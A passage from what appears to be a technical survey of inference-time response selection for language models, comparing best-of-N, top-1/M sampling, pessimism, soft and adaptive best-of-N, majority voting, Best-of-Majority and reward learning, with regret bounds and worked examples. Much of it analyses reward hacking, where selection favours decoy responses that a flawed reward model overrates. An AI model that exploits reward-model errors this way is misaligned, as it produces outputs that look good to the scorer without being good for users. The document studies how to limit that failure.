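The linear growth in N fits the running example well. At N = 5, the pool contains a decoy with probability 4.9%, and N × ε_pw is 6%. The corresponding term for expected reward, √N × ε_RM, is about 22%.

No method can do much better in general. Take any selection method, any ε below ½, and a reference policy that spreads its probability so finely that no single response has positive probability. There are then a true reward, a reward model with pairwise error at most ε, and a comparator for which the method's regret is at least

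⅙ × the minimum over M ≥ 1 of (M × ε + E_M).

In the proof, the reward model scores every response 0, so any method must return some small set of responses at most twice as often as the reference policy does. The true reward is 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere, and the comparator returns responses from the set much more often. Best-of-N matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor when N is well chosen. It also uses close to the minimum number of samples, because even with a perfect reward model, matching a comparator that needs a cap of M can take about M samples.

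These results do not contradict Huang and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a different objective and a different kind of error. Sriraman and Block point out that the earlier lower bounds place high rewards on responses the reference policy rarely gives. Such responses can dominate an average reward but have little effect on a win rate.

### Choosing at random from the top candidates

Tuned best-of-N still gets worse if N is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block maximize a policy's average score minus a penalty of R_max × E_M(π), where R_max is the highest possible score. The penalty is large enough that exceeding the cap never improves the penalized score. The best policy under the cap puts as much probability on the highest-scoring responses as the cap allows, so it is the reference policy restricted to the top 1/M of scores.

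The procedure draws N candidates, keeps the ⌈N/M⌉ with the highest scores, breaking ties at random, and returns one of those at random. With M = 10 and N = 100, for example, it returns one of the top ten. If N is no larger than M, it is ordinary best-of-N.

Its regret is at most a constant times

E_M + M × ε_pw + 1/N.

The reward-hacking term now contains M instead of N. Each candidate has at most a 1/⌈N/M⌉ chance of being returned, and the expected number of times a given response appears in the pool is N times its reference probability. The procedure therefore returns any response with probability at most N/⌈N/M⌉ times its reference probability, and this factor never exceeds M. Drawing more candidates only makes the top group in the pool more like the true top 1/M, and the 1/N term accounts for the difference.

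The table compares the success rates of best-of-N and this rule in the 20/79/1 example.

| N | 5 | 14 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64% | 83% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Top 1/10 | 64% | 82% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Top 1/5 | 64% | 75% | 86% | 89% | 93% |

In a very large pool, the top fifth contains all the decoys, which make up 1% of the pool, and acceptable responses that make up another 19%, so the rule succeeds 95% of the time. The top tenth contains the same decoys but acceptable responses that make up only 9% of the pool, so its success rate is 90%. The top fifth does worse in small pools because it sometimes includes plainly wrong responses.

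M still needs tuning. With M = 2, good responses fill less than half of the top group, and the success rate is only 40% in a large pool. With M = 100, the top group contains only decoys. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where protection against a large N is unnecessary.

### Where chi-squared pessimism does badly

Inference-time pessimism, which penalizes chi-squared divergence, also succeeds about 95% of the time in this example. But its weights depend on the sizes of the scores. Sriraman and Block prove that for any factor c, there is a problem on which pessimism with the best β has at least c times the win-rate regret of the top-1/M rule with the best M.

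The construction has three kinds of response. The most common kind is mediocre and has the lowest score. A less common kind is the best but scores only slightly higher, and a rare kind is the worst but has the top score. Pessimism gives the rare kind too much weight because its score is so far ahead, while the top-1/M rule treats all responses in the top group equally.

A small change to the running example has the same effect. If acceptable responses score 0.1 instead of 0.99, while decoys still score 1 and plainly wrong responses 0, the order is unchanged, so ε_pw is still 0.012 and the top-fifth rule still approaches 95%. But pessimism now succeeds at most 67% of the time, even with the best β. If acceptable responses score 0.01, no β raises its success rate above the 20% from answering once.

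The squared error in these versions is large, so Huang and colleagues' guarantee does not ensure good results there. The problem also comes partly from how the scores are scaled. If a designer first replaced each score with its percentile, pessimism could reach 94% in both versions.

### What a win rate can miss

A high win rate does not guarantee a high expected reward. Sriraman and Block prove this with a reward model that gives the same top score to a group of responses. The true reward is 0 on a small part of the group, chosen to include the responses the method favours, and very large on the rest. Shrinking that part drives ε_pw towards 0, and raising the reward on the rest makes the shortfall in expected reward arbitrarily large.

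That proof allows unlimited rewards, but a similar problem can arise when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the best 1% of responses have a true reward of 1, and the rest have slightly different rewards near 0. The reward model orders everything correctly except that it ranks the second-best 1% above the best 1%. Its pairwise error is 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002. In a large pool, the top-1/100 rule always returns a response from the second-best 1%. The rule's win rate is 98.5%, one point below the maximum of 99.5%, but it loses nearly all the available reward.

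This mistake has a much larger effect on squared error. If the reward model scores the second-best group near 1 and the best group near 0, ε_RM² is about 0.02, a hundred times the pairwise error. This is a reason to keep expected reward as the objective for tasks such as writing a working program, where a nearly correct answer may be worthless. Win rate is easier to defend for chat responses, whose quality is known only through comparisons.

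The choice of opponent also matters. Evaluations such as AlpacaEval often compare responses with those of a stronger model. Sriraman and Block extend their bounds to this case, but the reward-hacking term is multiplied by L, the largest ratio between the opponent's probability for a response and the reference policy's. If the stronger model often gives responses that the reference policy almost never produces, L is very large and the bounds are of little use.

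### Binary rewards

The choice between win rate and expected reward matters much less when every response is either acceptable or not. If a policy returns an acceptable response with probability s, then

W(π) = ½ × (1 − γ + s).

In the example, best-of-14 succeeds 83% of the time and so has a win rate of about 0.815, while a policy that always succeeds has a win rate of 0.9. Differences in win rate are exactly half the differences in success rate, so both measures rank methods in the same order. Tuned best-of-N is near-optimal in this case under both analyses, which disagree about its optimality only when rewards are graded.

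The two error measures can still differ greatly. Two acceptable responses are tied under a binary reward, and so are two unacceptable ones. A reward model that gives every response a different score breaks all these ties, at a cost of ½ each. Its pairwise error is therefore at least

½ × (γ² + (1 − γ)²),

which is never below ¼. With γ = 0.2 it is 0.34, even if every acceptable response outscores every unacceptable one and best-of-N fails only when the pool has nothing acceptable. The bound N × ε_pw is then useless by N = 3. The running example avoids this because its scores tie within each group. Most real reward models produce finely graded scores, so a designer would have to round them before the pairwise bound could be informative.

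### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-N changes best-of-N less drastically. It draws a pool and chooses each candidate with probability proportional to e^(r̂(x, y)/λ), where λ is a temperature the designer sets. As λ approaches 0, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as λ grows, it approaches a random choice from the pool. In a large pool, it approximates the policy that maximizes average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian et al., 2025) analyses the regret of smoothed best-of-N, and Hsu and colleagues cite it for their definition of regret.

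In the 20/79/1 example, with a very large pool, the success rates are:

| λ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 88% | 95% | 40% |

A well-chosen temperature does as well here as pessimism or the top-fifth rule. Setting the temperature too low is riskier than setting β too low, because the exponential magnifies even the 0.01 gap between the decoys and the acceptable responses. By contrast, pessimism still succeeded 86% of the time at β = 0.001.

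Best-of-Tails, Hsu and colleagues' method, moves between exponential and straight-line weights according to the scores on each prompt. It sorts the scores of the N candidates and takes the top K, with K about √N. It then estimates the tail parameter κ by the Hill estimator, the average over those K candidates of

ln((1 − the (K+1)th score) / (1 − the candidate's score)).

With 100 candidates, suppose the eleventh score is 0.90. If the top ten all score 0.91, the estimate is about 0.1. If they all score 0.99, it is 2.3. The method converts the estimate into a number α between 1 and 2,

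α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀),

and chooses each candidate with probability proportional to

(1 + (α − 1) × r̂(x, y)/λ)^(1/(α−1)).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-N. At α = 2, it is linear in the score. With λ = 0.1, a candidate that scores 1 has 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under the exponential rule, 2.9 times at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times at α = 2.

Unlike Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule, the straight-line version has no threshold below which a response gets zero weight. In the 20/79/1 example with λ = 0.1 and a large pool, it succeeds only 71% of the time because each of the many plainly wrong responses keeps a little weight. The pessimistic rule succeeds 95% of the time at β = 0.1.

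The theory behind the switch compares upper bounds on regret when κ is very large or very small, and the differences it predicts can be small. For small κ, straight-line weights raise the expected score by about κ²/λ, and exponential weights add another κ³/λ². With κ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the expected score rises by about 0.005 with straight-line weights and 0.0055 with exponential weights.

The experiments used GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three reference policies, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B, and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, Hsu and colleagues generated 4,096 responses, drew pools of up to 1,024 from them, and averaged the results over ten trials. They also tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 805 open-ended prompts from AlpacaFarm, where a separate reward model stood in for the true reward.

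The results appear as curves instead of tables of accuracies. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically improved and then declined as N grew, while pessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails did best on MATH with Mistral-7B and the Gemma reward model. It roughly matched best-of-N on MMLU with Llama-3-3B and the Llama reward model, and it roughly matched pessimism on GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma reward model. If the pessimistic baseline also lacked the threshold, that could partly explain why it levelled off early.

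Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the Hill estimate is noisy for pools of fewer than about 50. In the main experiments, they set κ₀ to the median of the κ estimates across prompts, so about half the prompts get an α above 1.5 with any reward model. This is a problem because the method can be more cautious on one prompt than on another, but a worse reward model does not by itself make it more cautious overall.

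### Spending more samples on some prompts

All these rules draw the same number of candidates for every prompt. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) keeps best-of-N's selection rule but varies N across prompts. It takes a small batch of prompts with a shared budget and tries to maximize the sum of their best scores.

Two prompts illustrate the benefit of allocating samples adaptively. A single sample succeeds with probability 95% on one and 5% on the other. With 25 samples each, the expected number of prompts with at least one success is 1.72. Drawing ten samples for each and using the remaining 30 on whichever prompt still lacks a success raises this to 1.87, because the easy prompt almost never needs more than ten.

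For real-valued scores, the method divides the first 75% of the sampling budget equally among the prompts. It estimates each prompt's score distribution by smoothing the observed scores, then simulates further draws to estimate how much they would raise the best score. It assigns the remaining samples one at a time to the prompt with the largest expected improvement. This greedy procedure would be optimal if the estimates were exact, because each extra sample on a prompt brings a smaller expected improvement than the one before. The system generates responses in two rounds, so it can still run many generations in parallel.

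Raman and colleagues tested 12 pairings of four language models with three reward models on 50 batches of five AlpacaEval prompts, with an average budget of 120 responses per prompt. They measured the adaptive method's win rate, which is how often its total score beat that of an equal allocation with the same budget, counting ties as half. The median win rate across batches was between 0.54 and 0.62, depending on the pairing, and the adaptive method won more than half the time on 76% to 100% of batches. It was competitive with equal allocations given budgets about 20% larger. Larger batches raised the average win rate, by as much as 0.15 for some pairings as the batch grew from 3 prompts to 20. Computing the allocation took less than a tenth of a second on average in the pairing they timed.

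These win rates use the reward model's own scores, so they show that the method finds higher-scoring responses with the same budget, but not necessarily better ones. The method may even increase reward hacking, because a prompt can seem worth more samples when rare errors on it receive very high scores. Adding scores across prompts also brings back the problem of scale. Raman and colleagues note that the scores often mean something only in comparison with other scores for the same prompt. If a reward model's scores happen to vary more on one prompt than on the others, the method will tend to give that prompt more of the budget, whether or not its responses have more room to improve.

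## Voting, and returning several answers

Majority voting, or self-consistency, chooses an answer without a reward model. It draws N responses, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the answer that appears most often. On a mathematics problem, responses that reach 42 by different methods all count as votes for 42.

As N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the reference policy, so the vote settles on the most probable answer. How quickly this happens depends on the margin Δ, the gap in probability between the first answer and the second. If the model can give A different answers, the vote returns the most probable one with probability at least

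1 − (A − 1) × e^(−NΔ²/2),

as *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves. Small margins are expensive. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that voting can need on the order of 1/Δ² samples, which is 100 for a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 for a margin of 0.01.

More samples help voting only if the model's most probable answer is right. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 responses from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. At least one response was correct on 88% of problems, but the accuracy of voting levelled off at 45% by about N = 64. A correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another. The model solved only 20% of the problems more than half the time, so most of voting's successes came from problems where the correct answer was the most common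 one but didn't have a majority.

### When acceptable answers split the vote

*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 stored responses, eight of which share the one correct answer. A vote among nine of them, drawn at random, picks that answer 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all agree with each other, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. The same scattering works against voting when many different answers are acceptable, because it splits the vote among them.

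If we reverse the labels in the second case, the eight matching responses are wrong and the 12 different ones are all acceptable. The vote is then right only 2.2% of the time, although 60% of the responses are acceptable. Gui and colleagues exclude this case from their accuracy bounds by assuming that all correct responses reduce to one answer.

The problem gets worse with more samples. Suppose 60% of a model's responses are acceptable, split among six answers with 10% each. Another 25% give the same wrong answer, and the remaining 15% give wrong answers that hardly ever repeat. Voting succeeds 60% of the time with one sample, about 12% with 50 and about 2% with 100. As the number of samples grows, the probability that voting returns the common wrong answer approaches 100%, even though ten responses include an acceptable one 99.99% of the time.

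Ranked votes could help. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) has the model rank several answers in each response instead of giving one. In instant-runoff voting, one of the paper's three counting rules, the answer with the fewest first-choice votes is dropped, and each of its votes passes to the next choice on that ballot. If every response with an acceptable first choice also ranked the other five acceptable answers above the wrong one, their 60% of the vote would eventually combine on one acceptable answer, which would win. Unlike ordinary voting, this requires the model to recognize good alternatives to its own answer.

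### Grouping answers by meaning

Exact matching also fails on summaries, programs and advice, because two responses rarely use the same words. Several recent methods therefore count similar responses as agreeing. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) uses an embedding model to turn each response into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then clusters the vectors and returns the response nearest the centre of the largest cluster.

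With Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-8B, this method beat choosing at random from the pool by up to 17 points on MATH500 and up to 4 points on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. On news summaries, the gain was about one point of Rouge-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. An older alternative, universal self-consistency, shows the model all its responses and asks it to pick the most consistent one. Ontalvilla and colleagues found that universal self-consistency often got worse as the pool grew, losing about two points on HumanEval with Llama, and that large pools did not fit in the model's context.

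Clustering relies on good responses resembling each other and bad ones being scattered. If the six acceptable answers in the example were paraphrases, clustering would merge them into one group, which would win with 60% of the votes. If they were as different as Euclid's and Euler's proofs, they would stay in separate clusters and the 25% answer would still win. Coarser clusters might not help, because a flawed version of Euclid's proof can resemble the correct version more than Euler's proof does.

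Some models also produce too little variety for voting to matter. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) tested a similar clustering method on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The method raised accuracy on mathematics by 10 to 29 points, but its largest gain on open-ended prompts was 0.30 on a ten-point scale, with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the largest cluster typically held 97% of the responses to an open-ended prompt, compared with 38% for the same model before instruction tuning. All 64 responses to "Should I buy a horse?" opened the same way and differed only in which factors they listed.

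The cluster measure may overstate how similar the responses are, since responses that share a template but differ in substance can be put in the same cluster. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, increased variety but lowered quality by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17 points. Ahmed and Elafifi also warn that when responses differ, returning the largest cluster systematically discards minority answers, even on questions where reasonable people disagree.

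### Scoring responses by the model's own probabilities

The model's own token probabilities can also serve as a score, without an extra model. *ETS* (2026) lists three such scores. The first is the average log-probability of the tokens in a response. The second is the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. The third, self-certainty, measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines self-certainty as the KL divergence between the next-token and uniform distributions, averaged over the response.

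All three use confidence as a sign of quality. The first can do worse than voting when a wrong answer is the most probable. If the answers in the split-vote example are single strings of equal length, the 25% answer has the highest average log-probability, so this rule returns it whenever it appears, which is in 94% of pools of ten. Ontalvilla and colleagues also found that self-certainty can become less accurate in larger pools. On MATH500 with Llama, its accuracy fell by about four points between N = 16 and N = 256.

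Other methods combine confidence with votes. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) tests two such methods. One gives low-entropy responses more weight, and the other counts only the votes of the lowest-entropy responses. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) ranks responses by self-certainty, gives more points to higher ranks, and adds up the points for each final answer. Under any such weighting, one of the six acceptable answers can beat the 25% answer in a large pool only if its votes carry, on average, more than 2.5 times the weight of that answer's votes.

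Confidence may not be very informative on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Voting hurt on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Using agreement or entropy to decide when to vote changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points compared with always voting at N = 64, and using the log-probability margin of the answer token also failed.

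### Best-of-Majority

Frequency is more useful when combined with a reward model. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that samples N responses and may return up to k different ones. The system's score is the true reward of the best response it returns, as in pass@k. This measure suits a programmer who can run five candidate programs and keep the one that works, but it doesn't count the effort of finding it.

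Best-of-Majority has a threshold α and works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy.
2. Calculate the share of the pool that each distinct response makes up.
3. Discard every response with a share below α.
4. Score the remaining responses with the reward model.
5. Return the k with the highest scores, or all of them if there are no more than k.

The filter estimates which responses the reference policy gives often. The method ignores the reward model's scores for rare responses because they may be badly wrong, which is another form of pessimism. It then uses the reward model to choose among the common responses, so a correct answer can win without being the most common. With α = 0, the filter does nothing and the method is best-of-N. If α is so high that only the most common response remains, the method becomes majority voting with one answer.

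The 20/79/1 example shows the benefit. Suppose all the acceptable responses share one final answer, which has a 20% share, and treat final answers as the responses. The recommended threshold, explained below, is 15%. In a large pool, the 1% decoys never pass it, and the reward model scores the acceptable answer above any plainly wrong answer that does. The success rate approaches 100%, compared with about 95% for a well-tuned pessimistic rule that uses only scores. If the decoys were instead a single answer with a 16% share, that answer would pass the filter and be selected.

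### Regret with k answers

Di and colleagues assume that each prompt has a unique best response, with a true reward of 1. The comparator policy always returns this response, so C is 1 divided by the response's probability under the reference policy. They write ε_opt for the reward model's error on that response. The table gives their results for worst-case regret, omitting constant factors.

| Method | Worst-case regret |
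|---|---|
| Majority voting, once N is large | at least 1 |
| Best-of-N, with N of at least C | at least the smaller of 1 and √(N/k) × ε_RM |
| Best-of-Majority, once N is large | at most ε_opt + √(C/k) × ε_RM |
| Any method, if C is at least 2k | at least ε_opt + √(C/k) × ε_RM |

An entry of 1 means that regret stays above a fixed positive number. For majority voting, the proof uses k mediocre responses with a true reward of ½, each at least twice as common as the best response. Voting returns these k responses and omits the best one, so its regret is ½. Multiplying each response's frequency by an increasing function of its exact reward does not prevent this in general, because for any fixed function the mediocre responses can be common enough to outvote the best one. Binary rewards are an exception, since giving unacceptable responses a weight of zero would remove them from the vote.

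The best-of-N proof uses 2k flawed responses that score slightly higher than the best one. They make up 4k/N of the reference policy's responses, so the pool is reasonably likely to contain at least k of them, which then fill all k places in the returned set. The larger N is, the rarer these responses can be, and the worse their true rewards can be for the same mean squared error. Their true rewards fall short by ¼ × √(N/k) × ε_RM. As in Huang and colleagues' lower bound for one answer, the problem used in the proof changes with N.

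Nobody has proved a matching upper bound for best-of-N with several answers. The proof for one answer compares best-of-N with rejection sampling. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) explain in the first version of their paper that this comparison is hard to extend to k different responses, and they conjecture that best-of-N cannot achieve the 1/√k improvement.

### Why Best-of-Majority improves with k

With α = 3/(4C), the full bound for Best-of-Majority is

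ε_opt + 2 × √(C/k) × ε_RM + 5C × e^(−N/(32C)).

The last term is the chance that the filter makes a serious mistake. The best response has probability 1/C, and the threshold is three quarters of that, which leaves room for sampling error. Di and colleagues show that, unless it makes such a mistake, which is unlikely, the filter keeps every response whose probability is at least 1/C and removes every response whose probability is below 1/(4C). There may be infinitely many rare responses, too many to bound the chance of a mistake on each one and add the results, so they sort these responses into at most 4C groups, each with total probability at most 1/(2C), and show that no group is likely to reach the threshold.

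If the filter works but the method still leaves out the best response, then the k responses it returned all scored at least as high as the best one, and so at least 1 − ε_opt. A returned response can be worse than the best by more than ε_opt only if the reward model overrates it, so the whole set can be bad only if the reward model overrates all k responses.

The mean squared error limits how badly it can do that. Each surviving response has a probability of at least 1/(4C), so the squared errors on the k responses sum to at most 4C × ε_RM². Their average is therefore at most 4C × ε_RM²/k, and the smallest error is at most the square root of that. This gives the middle term, which is 0.45 for one answer and 0.20 for five when C = 20 and ε_RM = 0.05.

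To prove that no method can do much better, Di and colleagues consider 2k responses with the same probability, 1/C, and the same score. One has a true reward of 1, and the others have slightly lower true rewards. Since the probabilities and scores don't distinguish the best response, any method that returns k of the responses misses the best one at least half the time, averaged over which response is best.

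More samples do not weaken the guarantee, because N appears only in the last term, which shrinks as N grows. But making that term small can require a very large pool. With C = 20, it falls below 0.01 only once N reaches about 5,900. The threshold also depends on C, which a designer would have to guess or tune.

### Many acceptable answers, each of them rare

Di and colleagues leave open how to define coverage when several responses are equally good. Their upper bound still holds in that case, because the proof works for any single acceptable answer with a true reward of 1. However, C is then 1 divided by the probability of that answer, instead of 1/γ.

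In the split-vote example, each acceptable answer has probability 10%, so C is 10 and the threshold is 7.5%. With N = 100, an answer must appear at least eight times to survive. Each acceptable answer survives about 79% of the time, and at least one of the six almost always survives. The wrong answer with probability 25% survives too, but its extra votes no longer matter. If the reward model scores it below the acceptable answers, Best-of-Majority succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, while voting succeeds about 2% of the time. If the reward model scores the wrong answer higher, returning one response fails, but returning two works whenever an acceptable answer also survives. Majority voting with k = 2 also succeeds in a large pool, because only one wrong answer is more common than the acceptable ones.

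The method does much worse if the same 60% is spread more thinly. The table shows how the recommended settings change. The last column is the N at which the final term of the bound falls to 0.01.

| Acceptable answers | Probability of each | C | Threshold | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 10 | 7.5% | about 2,700 |
| 60 | 1% | 100 | 0.75% | about 35,000 |
| 600 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.075% | about 420,000 |

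The reward-model term also grows tenfold from the first row to the last, even though γ is 0.6 in every row. At that γ, six samples contain an acceptable answer more than 99% of the time, so best-of-N with an exact checker would do equally well in all three rows.

Keeping the old threshold is even worse. With 60 acceptable answers, N = 100 and a threshold of 7.5%, the filter nearly always removes every acceptable answer and leaves only the wrong one, so even a perfect reward model has no acceptable answer to choose. In free text, almost every response is unique and has a share of 1/N, so the filter either keeps everything, which is best-of-N, or removes everything and returns nothing. Grouping equivalent answers first avoids this only if the acceptable answers fall into a few large groups.

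### Experiments

Di and colleagues tested the method on mathematics questions with one correct final answer, which suits their assumption of a unique best response. They sampled solutions from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, grouped them by final answer, and scored each group by averaging the scores that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, gave its solutions. They drew 2,000 solutions per question for GSM8K and 500 per question for MATH-500 and AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one of the k returned answers was correct. Best-of-Majority used α = 0.005.

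| Task | k | Majority voting | Best-of-N | Best-of-Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 85.3 |
| GSM8K | 3 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 92.4 |
| MATH-500 | 1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
| MATH-500 | 3 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| AIME24 | 1 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| AIME24 | 3 | 46.7 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| AIME24 | 10 | 60.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |

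Best-of-Majority was usually ahead for small k, but best-of-N matched or beat it at k = 10 on two of the three tasks. The differences on AIME24 are hard to interpret because each problem is worth 3.3 points. Best-of-Majority also did well with a weaker reward model, InternLM2-reward. With a smaller reference policy, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it matched best-of-N on GSM8K and beat it on the other two tasks.

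Di and colleagues also varied N from 100 to 2,000 on AIME24, with k at 1, 3 and 5. Best-of-N tended to get worse as N grew, while Best-of-Majority stayed roughly level and beat both alternatives at N = 200 and above.

The choice of α explains much of the pattern across k. On AIME24, raising α to 0.015 kept accuracy at 60% for every k from 2 to 10, because the filter had removed the correct answers that a longer list could have included. Lowering it to 0.003 gave 56.7% at k = 1, one more problem solved than best-of-N, and 73.3% at k = 10, the same as best-of-N.

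## When the reward has to be learned

Best-of-N, pessimism and Best-of-Majority all require a finished reward model. Hanneke, Wang and Xu drop this requirement. In their setting, the designer knows only that the true reward belongs to some reward class, and must learn it from labelled examples. They ask which reward classes make reliable selection possible. They call the problem weak-to-strong learning because it uses a reference policy that only has to be right some of the time to build a selector that should be right almost always.

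### Training data and the definition of success

The selector learns from m prompts, each with N labelled responses from the reference policy, then chooses among N unlabelled responses to a new prompt. All prompts come independently from a fixed distribution, rewards are binary, and the problem is realizable.

The coverage assumption is that, for almost every prompt, a single response sampled from the reference policy is acceptable with probability at least γ. This makes the pool for a new prompt likely to contain an acceptable response, so the selector can rule out any reward function under which the whole pool is unacceptable.

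A reward class is alignment learnable if a learning method can, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, produce a selector that returns an acceptable response to a new prompt with probability at least 1 − ε. For each choice of γ, ε and δ, a single learning method and fixed, finite values of N and m must achieve this for every true reward in the class, every distribution of prompts and every reference policy with coverage γ.

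The learner receives the true reward of every training candidate, even though the paper's title refers to "unknown rewards". With 1,000 prompts and 15 candidates each, someone has to supply 15,000 correctness labels. This is realistic if, for example, the training problems come with an answer key and the new ones do not.

Preference data, which developers collect more often, contain less information than correctness labels. Suppose that γ is 0.2 and that people always prefer an acceptable response to an unacceptable one. Of random pairs of responses, 64% contain two unacceptable responses, 32% contain one of each, and 4% contain two acceptable ones. The preferred response is therefore acceptable only 36% of the time, and the preference label doesn't show when, whereas correctness labels on the same two responses would. Hanneke, Wang and Xu leave learning from preferences as an open problem.

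### When it is enough to fit a reward function

The obvious approach is to find a function in the reward class that agrees with all the training labels, then use it as the reward model. This works for any finite class. Suppose a function mislabels at least one candidate in more than a share ε of pools. It agrees with all m training pools with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and so at most e^(−εm). If the class 𝓡 contains |𝓡| functions, the chance that any such function survives is at most |𝓡| × e^(−εm), which is δ or less once

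m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |𝓡| + ln(1/δ)).

For a class of a million functions, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 369 labelled pools. Any surviving function then classifies every candidate correctly in at least 95% of new pools, so selection fails on at most 5% of prompts, plus those whose pools contain no acceptable candidate.

In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) prove a bound of the same form for learning to check step-by-step solutions. They extend it to infinite classes with finite VC dimension, which adds a factor that grows with the logarithm of the longest solution's length. They also warn that such a guarantee covers only solutions like those in the training data. If a model keeps revising its reasoning until the verifier accepts it, the final solution may differ from those. The selection problem here avoids this because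 the training and test candidates come from the same reference policy.

The labels on unacceptable candidates are important because a function that accepts everything agrees with any set of correct demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues show that choosing a function only by its agreement with demonstrations can fail even when the reward class is finite.

### The alignment dimension

The alignment dimension resembles the VC dimension, but it considers only pairs in which one response is good and the other is bad.

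A triple consists of a prompt and two responses to it. Given d triples, there are 2^d ways to choose one response in each as the good one. The class shatters the triples if, for every such choice, some function in the class gives reward 1 to each chosen response and reward 0 to the other response in its triple. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some collection of d triples, or infinity if there is no largest d.

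Hanneke, Wang and Xu prove that a reward class is alignment learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. Their method for the finite case learns to compare two responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

Several triples can share a prompt, but then they cannot share a response, because some patterns would require that response to be good in one triple and bad in another. Suppose there is only one prompt, with 20 possible responses, and any subset of them could be the acceptable set. The VC dimension is 20, but the alignment dimension is 10, since 20 responses make only 10 non-overlapping pairs.

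The alignment dimension is never larger than the VC dimension. If a class shatters d triples, it can mark each triple's first response good or bad in every combination, which is what VC shattering requires. A finite VC dimension is therefore sufficient for alignment learnability.

The earlier example of summaries with an unknown length limit has alignment dimension 0, because the shorter of two summaries is acceptable whenever the longer one is. The selector can therefore return the shortest candidate without any training. If the limit could vary arbitrarily from prompt to prompt, the VC dimension would be infinite, but the shortest candidate would still be the right choice. If there were a single unknown minimum length as well as a maximum, the alignment dimension would be 1, because either of two summaries of different lengths could be the only acceptable one.

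The alignment dimension is infinite if, for example, there are infinitely many prompts with two possible responses each, A and B, and exactly one is acceptable on each prompt, with no pattern to which. The class then shatters any number of these pairs. Suppose prompts are drawn uniformly from a million of these, the reference policy gives A and B equally often, and the training set has 1,000 prompts. The selector can only guess on the prompts missing from the training set, which are at least 99.9% of the total, so it is wrong on about half of them. More samples from the reference policy do not help, because they contain no information about which response is acceptable.

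This example depends on γ being at most ½. If the reference policy gave the acceptable response 60% of the time on every prompt, majority voting would find it without training. The class is still not alignment learnable, because the definition requires success for every γ.

### An infinite VC dimension with no need for training data

Hanneke, Wang and Xu give three examples in which a natural approach fails on a class that is alignment learnable. One uses the class described earlier, in which A is acceptable on every prompt and B on an arbitrary subset of them, so a selector can prefer A. This class has infinite VC dimension but alignment dimension 0, because B is never the only acceptable response.

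Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the usual way to learn from labelled data, can fail here because it picks any function in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. Suppose B is never acceptable, and the reference policy gives A and B equally often. The function that accepts B on every prompt outside the training set makes no training mistakes, so ERM may pick it. A and B then have the same score on a new prompt. If the system breaks ties in favour of B, it is wrong whenever B appears. If it breaks them at random, it is wrong half the time, which is no better than drawing one response from the reference policy.

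ERM could also return the function that rejects B on every new prompt, and best-of-N would then work perfectly. Both functions fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one ERM returns.

Treating the set of acceptable candidates as a single label does not help either. The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension is the relevant measure for classification with many labels. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a finite collection of labellings such that, for every labelling in the collection and every input, another labelling in the collection differs from it only on that input. In this example, a pool with both responses has the label {A} or {A, B}. Every combination of these labels is possible across prompts, so the DS dimension is infinite.

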